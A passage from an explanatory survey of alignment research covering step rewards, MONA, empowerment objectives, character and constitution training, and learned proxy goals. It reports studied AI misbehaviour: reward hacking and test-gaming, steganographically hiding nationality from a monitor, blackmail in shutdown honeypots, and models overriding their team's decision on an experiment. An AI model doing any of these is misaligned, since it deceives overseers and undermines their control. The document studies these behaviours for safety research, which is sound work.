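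The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, in which the large PRM labelled solutions in place of humans. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data, even when the large PRM also supplied the outcome labels, which gave better guidance on right answers with faulty reasoning. Part of the advantage must therefore come from locating the mistake, not just detecting that there was one.

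An earlier study of primary-school mathematics found little difference between the two kinds of label. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training it on the PRM's scores would have given it a chance to learn what the PRM gets wrong.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models trained mainly on outcomes. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rewarded the first model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for following a set format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. During training, the model's first-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

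DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave up on them. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step outside well-structured problems. They also found it hard to tell whether a step was correct, since automatic labels could be poor and people couldn't label enough steps. Finally, models learned to exploit the PRM, and retraining it took extra computation.

The company reported these as lessons from failed attempts, not as a controlled comparison. It still found PRMs good at ranking finished answers, so its experience doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. Training a model against a PRM for thousands of steps puts far more optimization pressure on the PRM than using it to pick from a list of answers.

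But because the reward ignored R1-Zero's reasoning, that reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. This reward also scored the process, but a simple rule could compute it.

### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how easily step rewards can be exploited, partly because they use different baselines for comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models (PRMs) as harder to hack than outcome reward models (ORMs), which are also learned networks. *VeriGate* (2026) treats PRMs as more vulnerable, but it compares them with a trustworthy check of the final answer, so both claims can be true. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that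 verifiable rewards had removed a weakness in how answers are scored, and PRMs bring it back in how steps are scored. It proposes checking each step with a program instead.

How a model might exploit a PRM depends on how the designer combines the step scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as a sum over steps. If a solution needs ten steps and each scores 0.9, the total is 9. Adding ten steps that only restate known facts, each scoring 1, would raise the total to 19. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can produce overlong reasoning when nothing constrains the answer as a whole. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would instead favour leaving steps out, as rewarding the probability of a whole answer made answers too short.

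*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also argues that PRMs have the same guarantee as potential-based shaping, that the best policy stays the best. This is true only if the reward for each step is the change in a potential, such as the share of valid steps so far, and the potential returns to zero at the end. Raw step scores don't have this guarantee. Without discounting, shaping doesn't change the differences in total reward between answers, so GRPO, which normally gives each answer a single score, would learn nothing from it.

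Recent methods tend to combine step feedback with checks of the final answer. *VeriGate* adds step feedback to GRPO while keeping the final-answer check. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a PRM to estimate whether each step breaks a sound argument or repairs a broken one. Final-answer labels help train it on solutions without step labels. This PRM outperformed earlier ones both at choosing answers and in reinforcement learning. Outperforming other PRMs is easier than outperforming a reliable check of the answer, so DeepSeek's choice still looks reasonable where such a check exists.

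When agents use tools or browse the web, developers often can't tell whether a single action was correct, so they have to estimate this from the final outcome. Any flaw in how they measure outcomes then carries over into the step rewards.

### Approval in place of consequences

Step rewards also don't stop an agent from planning a trick that takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to make a harmless-looking move because it makes cheating possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected return. MONA instead favours the action $a$ with the highest

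$$r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer understands well enough to approve. MONA shortens the agent's planning horizon to one step to protect the designer from errors in the reward, whereas Jiang and colleagues shortened it to protect the agent from errors in its model of the world.

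The simplest of the three test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score with both boxes. Blocking the camera increases the total reward even if it takes 20 extra steps, because those steps subtract only 0.2. MONA doesn't credit the act of blocking with the later reward for the second box, and the overseer doesn't approve of the move. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, a neural-network agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per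 cent of the time.

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole task. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, it earned less training reward, but its code did better on high-quality hidden tests.

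In the other, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application had almost no effect on the decision. The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, since the model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign.

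MONA lost no performance on the designer's goal in these tests. The loan model scored about as well as possible without using nationality. But the researchers had designed the tasks so that the extra reward came from cheating, so the tests can't show how much useful performance MONA would lose elsewhere. The loss would be greatest where the overseer can't see the value of the best strategy in advance. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose reward hacking they think developers can still detect and correct.

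### How approval can fail

MONA uses the overseer's forecast as its correlate of good consequences, and an agent can still exploit that forecast within a single step. It could flatter the overseer or make a bad action sound useful. In the programming task, the model could also write code that just returns the answers the tests expect. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge. MONA removes only the incentive from this training, so a model could still carry out a scheme spanning several steps for other reasons, such as a character it acquired elsewhere.

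The protection weakens if approval depends on the outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its success determined the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy picked up on the tone. Even a forecast of the outcome can cause this problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would work, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without reporting the cheating.

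The overseer doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent could still learn the intended behaviour if it optimized over a somewhat longer horizon. But a longer horizon also made cheating more likely, so a poor overseer leaves the designer with a narrower range of horizons that are long enough for the agent to learn the task and short enough to make cheating unlikely.

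Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two small learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, and an agent that mostly fails has little chance to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The setup also needed examples labelled as cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cheating that the overseer can't recognize. So it remains unclear whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

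### Keeping a person's options open

An assistant that tries to fulfil a person's wishes must estimate them, and it may pursue the errors in its estimate. Asking people whether they are satisfied has a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that reduces users' control in the long run.

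Empowerment, which earlier sections treated as a reward for an agent's own influence, can also measure a person's influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

$$\max_{p(a^n \mid s_t)} I(a^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t),$$

where $a^n$ is the person's next $n$ actions and $s_{t+n}$ is the state they lead to. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that knowing the actions would reveal about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If a person must leave a hall by one of four doors to different rooms, their empowerment is 2 bits. If someone locks two of the doors, it falls to 1 bit. An assistant that unlocks them raises it again without knowing which room the person wants.

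The maximum is hard to compute, so recent work uses "effective empowerment", the same mutual information calculated from how the person actually behaves. Someone who always takes the left door has an effective empowerment of zero, however many doors are open, because their choice never varies. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment directly could therefore be rewarded for making a decisive person's choices less predictable.

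Options are also usually a means to something else. An assistant rewarded for preserving them might discourage any choice that rules out other options, such as accepting a job.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code. Such assistants often write a long block containing a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write only the predictable part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

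The method cuts a finished program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the text after the cut is. It keeps the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta,$$

and trains the assistant to write that continuation and stop. With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation's probability must stay above about 0.80. If the next four fragments have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.46, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

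Empowerment is limited because a person's next action can't carry more information about the future than the action itself contains. Predictable text contains little information, so writing it gives the programmer little influence. But unpredictable text doesn't necessarily give the programmer useful influence. For example, choosing between two variable names affects the rest of the text because the name recurs, but the program runs identically either way.

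Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model playing the programmer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, Empower more than doubled the simulated programmer's success rate compared with the strongest alternative. Then 18 people each worked on programming problems with two assistants, without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent said they would prefer to use the Empower assistant.

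The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1 per cent. The alternative made about 333, of which people accepted 6.2 per cent. Each person therefore accepted fewer suggestions from Empower on average, about 17 compared with 21, but deleted less of what they had accepted. The alternative was an untrained model limited to 20 fragments per suggestion, and its suggestions were almost twice as long, so people may have preferred shorter and rarer interruptions. The study also used a much looser threshold ($\eta = 4$, or a probability of about 0.06) than the simulation. Asking people which assistant they would enjoy using measures short-term satisfaction, not whether they had more control.

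Empower learns from finished programs, so it gains nothing by changing how the programmer behaves, unlike an agent rewarded for effective empowerment. Ellis and colleagues warn of a different danger, that someone might train an assistant to maximize its own empowerment. This would use the same formula, with the assistant's actions in place of the person's, but would produce an agent that seeks power.

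### When helping one person restricts another

Opening doors for one person can close them for someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows the percentage of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

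| What the assistant can do | Empower the user | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Inferring the user's goal was at least as bad for the bystander as empowering the user in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in the last two. The problem therefore comes from serving only one person, and empowerment reduced it when the assistant was powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and so freezes the bystander. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculations already treated the bystander's movements as random.

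Some of the losses came from the assistant's inaction. When a layout trapped the bystander in a corner behind a box, the assistant left the box there, whereas random moves would sometimes have freed the bystander. The percentages count any loss of empowerment, however small, so they don't show how serious the harm was.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each person and know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes difficult in a crowd.

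*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines many people's power fairly, both between people and over time. Combining power over time is risky. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on rewards for advanced AI, distinguishes between people remaining in control and people ending up in control. An AI could take control away now, return it much later, and still ensure that people end up in control.

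Yang and colleagues' assistant added up discounted empowerment, which allows the same trade. With a discount of 0.99, a person who always has 2 bits of empowerment contributes a total of 200. A person who has none for ten steps and 3 bits from then on contributes about 271, so the assistant would prefer to take away all of a person's influence for ten steps if that raised their empowerment from 2 bits to 3 afterwards. Requiring a minimum level at every step would rule this out, but the designer would have to choose that level for each person.

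## Teaching reasons and character instead of the target behaviour

A rule such as a minimum level of empowerment protects people only from harms its designer thought of. Developers of language models also want good behaviour to carry over to situations nobody foresaw. The direct approach is to train a model on examples of that behaviour. In 2026, several groups instead trained models on the reasons for the behaviour, or on descriptions of a character that would behave that way, and then tested them in situations unlike those in training.

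### Training on the test

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a set of honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a language model to misbehave. In the best-known one, a model with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 summary of its later work, its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

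In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour mainly to the text Claude first learned from, which includes science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the model had little practice at acting alone with tools. In most of their experiments, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved on three honeypots, tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

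They first generated scenarios much like the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained Claude to imitate them. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

Next, the researchers changed how the model explained itself. They added an instruction, as it wrote its responses, to weigh its role carefully, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They then trained Claude on the responses without that instruction. The responses described the same behaviour as before but included more reasoning about the ethics of the choice. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent when they enlarged the set to 85 million tokens.

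In the third set, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model, which only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals instead. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the honeypots as the 85 million tokens of direct training.

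| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model resists and discusses ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### What the rewriting contributed

The last two rows do not by themselves show that indirect training works better, because the 85-million-token set already included ethical reasoning. Both sets taught reasons, but they differed in who faced the dilemma and in how the researchers produced the responses.

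Claude drafted each response in the advice set with part of its constitution in view, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the response to match the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewrite, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19 per cent. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 per cent, an increase within the margin of error.

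Advice without the rewrite was therefore barely better than no added training, and slightly worse than the plainest honeypot transcripts. Moving the dilemma to the user achieved little by itself. Nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the responses, and the researchers don't report giving the honeypot responses the same final rewrite. With that rewrite, 3 million tokens of direct training might have worked just as well. A fair test would compare honeypots and advice, each with and without the rewrite, at the same number of tokens.

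Rewriting the responses to follow the constitution more closely may also have changed several things at once, including the reasons, the advice and the quality of the writing. The honeypot experiment isolates the effect of reasons somewhat better, because every response in both versions resisted the temptation, and the results were similar when the researchers cut all the sets to 8,000 transcripts. But its extra instruction also asked for openness and deference to people, so those responses may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations.

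### A test that stops being informative

Developers use a honeypot to learn how a model would behave in many other situations. Training on similar honeypots can improve the model's score without improving its behaviour in those situations, since the model may have learned only to recognize that kind of story. This training directly optimizes the test result, which is a correlate of good character.

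Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models, on the artificial honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The advice set also did better than either honeypot set on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour, although the difference in rewriting affects this comparison too.

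A developer who keeps the honeypots out of training can still treat a good score as evidence of how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations, but that evidence is limited. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, so the test no longer distinguishes good models from better ones.

In a new scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model working as a research agent has objected to an experiment on another AI, but its team has decided to go ahead. Five recent Claude models blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, though they told the team what they had done. Several other companies' models did the same. The researchers were searching for failures, so these rates don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the results show that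 a model can refuse to blackmail anyone and still override the people it works for when it has an ethical objection.

### Documents and stories about good character

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Claude wrote imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed its constitution, along with fiction about AIs that behaved admirably. Researchers had already used documents of this kind to implant factual beliefs in models. The stories described a character's reasons and inner life as well as its actions. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

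Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wrote these stories to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

When the researchers turned the documents about the constitution into questions and answers, models recalled its contents less well and made up more. The researchers suggest that a model first learns most facts from documents, and learns mainly how the assistant talks from conversations. Training on a conversation about unfamiliar facts could therefore teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

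*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports a similar advantage in teaching compassion towards animals, a value that developers mostly neglect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77 per cent on a test of this compassion after training on documents, and 40 per cent after training on questions and answers. But the documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens and the questions and answers only 0.19 million, so the amount of text could explain much of the gap. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions.

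Claude's improvement lasted longer in Anthropic's tests. Kutasov and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour to several versions of a small Claude model, some trained on the constitutional documents and some not. The versions that started better stayed ahead. This was a mild test of durability, because the later training rewarded behaviour that the documents also encouraged.

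The benefits of different kinds of training added up, with documents, good conversations and varied reinforcement learning each reducing misbehaviour further. The researchers' impression is that teaching principles together with demonstrations works best. Listing tools in ordinary chat exercises also sped up improvement, even though the exercises never required them. All these experiments used one developer's models, data and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results.

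### Model Spec Midtraining

Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, on another company's models. A model spec is a document like Claude's constitution. The model reads many generated documents about the spec after its general training on text, but before it sees any examples of the behaviour.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026) describes their simplest experiment, in which two identical models were first trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. One model's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's to a concern for affordability. Both models were then trained on the same examples of these preferences. Afterwards, the first favoured pro-American positions on policy,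 while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. Since the examples were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

The documents had to state that the value caused the preference, and mentioning both in the same training data was not enough. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the first model was just trained on a lot of pro-American text.

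The main experiment used scenarios in which an agent about to be shut down could blackmail people, steal data or spy. Midtraining reduced the average rate of harmful actions from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B and from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. With deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its written rules, the rates were 14 and 48 per cent respectively. The Decoder also reports that midtraining needed 10 to 60 times less of the later example data for comparable results.

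Specs that explained the values behind their rules worked better than lists of rules. Models given only rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to permit harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rule was meant to prevent. Specific guidance also worked better than a general instruction to behave like an ethical human. The study covered one kind of misbehaviour and did not test whether the effect would persist after reinforcement learning.

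### Describing a cautious character

Developers can also describe a character without giving many reasons for it. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted models to be cautious about gambling with money and other resources. The idea is that people could pay a badly motivated but cautious AI to cooperate, because it would prefer a modest, certain payment to a risky attempt at seizing much more.

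The description, which they also call a constitution, includes an exact degree of caution. The agent values an amount of money $x$ by

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}.$$

An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing is worth about 38 dollars to this agent, so it would take a guaranteed 40 dollars instead. Since $u$ never rises above zero, even an even chance of unlimited money or nothing is worth only about 69 dollars. The agent still takes good bets, such as a 75 per cent chance of 600 dollars over a guaranteed 5 dollars.

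To train the character, Dhoot and colleagues let a model $\pi_\theta$ answer open-ended questions $x$ about risky decisions. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_0$, had the constitution $c$ in its prompt and judged how probable each answer $y$ was. Training minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid c, x)\big],$$

so the model learned to answer as if it had the constitution in front of it. It never saw the numerical menus of gambles that made up the main test.

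On those menus, character training worked about as well as training directly on them. The researchers then changed the format, for example by hiding the decision in a longer task, requiring a tool call or describing the odds in words. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the cautious choice in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for the directly trained ones. Without a menu, directly trained models often reverted to the answer format from their training and staked the whole budget. But on two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The Qwen comparison also uses the best of 12 versions of the constitution, which favours the character method somewhat.

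In all four models, statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures for handling risky decisions, and extra worked examples usually made the results worse. But the larger Gemma model became too cautious whenever a gamble was close to the intended limit, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended.

### A few contrary examples

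In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well the effects of training on documents survive later training towards the opposite behaviour. In their invented setting, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It first trains on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who either follow a charter that shares the work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. It then trains on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter is also the cheapest.

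When the principles disagreed, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the models learned from identical examples. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that contradicted the documents. After this change, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

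A learner looking for a consistent principle could reasonably switch principles here. The other 98 per cent of examples fit both principles, so only the replaced ones showed which principle the examples followed. Choosing the cheapest crew explained all the charter model's examples, while the charter explained 98 per cent. The documents settled which principle the model learned only while both explained the examples equally well.

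Yet the charter model's answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the difference in its behaviour.

Documents were also weak at teaching rules that the examples left out. When the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, training on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. These gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them, so some of the apparent learning from principles may be learning from demonstrations in the documents. Most of these results come from a single training run in an artificial setting, and developers may have better private methods.

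### Rewarding a good character for misbehaving

Reinforcement learning can work against a character much more persistently than 164 examples do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the researchers say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it a constitution, under which it was supposed to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, and prefer America and certain cheeses.

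They then rewarded the model for breaking the rule against harm, but only on harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60 per cent in the same time, and after 120 steps they were at about the same level as the original. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65 per cent. Training in a character without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the rule didn't cause the slowdown.

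In 92 per cent of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning included such an argument in 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary exercise. Reminding the trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

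In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on a separate set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. On another set, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

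Some of the character survived in situations the new reward didn't cover. After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models still gamed short writing tasks about half as often as the original model did. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on an honesty test, while the original model lied more. They mostly kept their preferences in cheese, but their preference for America often weakened, even when the later training didn't oppose the constitution. Both kinds of training also made the models somewhat more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios like Anthropic's.

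The essay *RL creates split personas* offers an explanation for this pattern. Rewarding a model for cheating teaches it both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in situations like the rewarded one. Training in other situations cancels the general lesson but leaves the specific one. A strong character would then survive in most contexts, and making excuses would be an easy way to reconcile it with the rewarded behaviour. The essay reports no new experiments, but Khursheed and colleagues' results fit its explanation.

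### Whether the reasons helped

Khursheed and colleagues also compared three constitutions with the same rules. The first gave no reasons for the rules, the second said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For example, the third said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The reasons made little difference. The three models became about equally harmful and made excuses about equally often, and the two tested on programming cheated at similar rates.

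This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that explaining values prevents excuses, but the reason given here was odd. Avoiding harm for the sake of America's reputation gives a model no reason to care about the person harmed, and the preference for America was one of the first things to weaken. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution. Their result is good evidence that attaching just any value to a rule won't protect it, but it doesn't settle whether a better reason would.

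### What kind of agent the examples suggest

Kutasov and colleagues propose that reasons and stories help by giving the model a fuller picture of the character it is playing, so that training on some of its traits brings out the others. A model could refuse to commit blackmail because it objects to coercion or because it recognizes a familiar trap. A transcript that shows only the refusal is consistent with either reason, but the two would lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

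A simplified calculation shows how much difference reasons could make. Suppose the two characters are equally plausible at first and both always refuse. Refusals alone, however many, leave them equally plausible. But if the principled character discusses the ethics in 80 per cent of its refusals and the other does so in 20 per cent, each refusal with such a discussion multiplies the odds in favour of the principled character by four. After five, the odds are 1,024 to 1. Documents and stories would change the starting odds, so they could settle an ambiguous case but still be outweighed by a few clear counterexamples. Real training doesn't calculate odds like this, but the cheese and dispatcher experiments both fit the idea.

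Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a honeypot when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied to only one character. Even after the constitutional training, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

Documents about AI behaviour may help for reasons other than giving the model a character to imitate. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well and the other on the same number about AIs choosing badly. After further training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, the two scored about the same on most realistic conversation tests. Both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On one test, the model trained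 on documents about bad AIs did best. On tests where the models acted as agents, the average differences were not significant. If imitation explained the benefit, bad examples shouldn't help.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the subject of misbehaviour more prominent, so that later training taught good behaviour more efficiently. The documents may also have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested. Repeating Anthropic's experiments with documents about badly behaved AIs would help test the first explanation. To test the second, researchers could measure how often each model recognizes a test and compare the models' behaviour in cases taken from real use.

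Breadth is another candidate. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small number of realistic conversations, rather than documents of this kind, into ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 tests, the model did better than one with equal training. Even conversations about health alone improved its behaviour on unrelated subjects, including reward hacking. The model also resisted later training on bad medical advice better than a model with no reinforcement learning, although Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general might explain this.

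Directly rewarded behaviour can therefore generalize widely when the examples express a broad trait. The reward may still work by changing how the model represents its own character, so this result challenges the need for documents more than it challenges the proposed mechanism. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would need equally varied and well-written demonstrations with no explanations or irrelevant ones.

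A model may also represent a character differently from how its developers describe it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values taken from Claude's constitution. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted this better (0.45). These models learned from examples rather than explanations, so the study doesn't test whether teaching reasons works. But researchers could use its method to check the mechanism by measuring whether documents that explain a rule bring the model's internal representation of the rule closer to that of the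 intended value, and whether that change predicts how the model behaves in new situations.

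## What the trained model itself comes to pursue

A language model that earns reward when its code passes tests may learn to write good code. It may also learn to satisfy whatever tests it finds, or to work out what its grader is looking for. As long as the tests are good, all of these earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which of them the model learns.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers trained models that choose actions by searching for those that best meet an objective of their own. It calls such a model proxy-aligned if its objective differs from the training objective but tends to be correlated with it during training. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that has learned to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. In a home with a potted plant, it may vacuum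 up the soil.

A model can also learn a correlate without searching for anything, like the mouse that went to the dish instead of the cheese. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a medical network that learned to identify which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of pneumonia. In both cases, the designers had trained on the goal itself. Whether designers train a model on the goal or on a correlate, the model may therefore learn to pursue something else.

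### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is unlikely to be a trained agent's main aim. In a policy-gradient update, the reward only determines how much more or less likely the agent's recent actions become in similar situations. The policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. On this view, an agent would come to value reward mainly if thoughts about reward were already guiding its successful actions.

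Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, and presses a button to reinforce its behaviour whenever it succeeds. The robot succeeds by recognizing rubbish, grabbing it and carrying it to the bin, so training strengthens those habits. Later the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it has come to care about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would teach it to press buttons instead.

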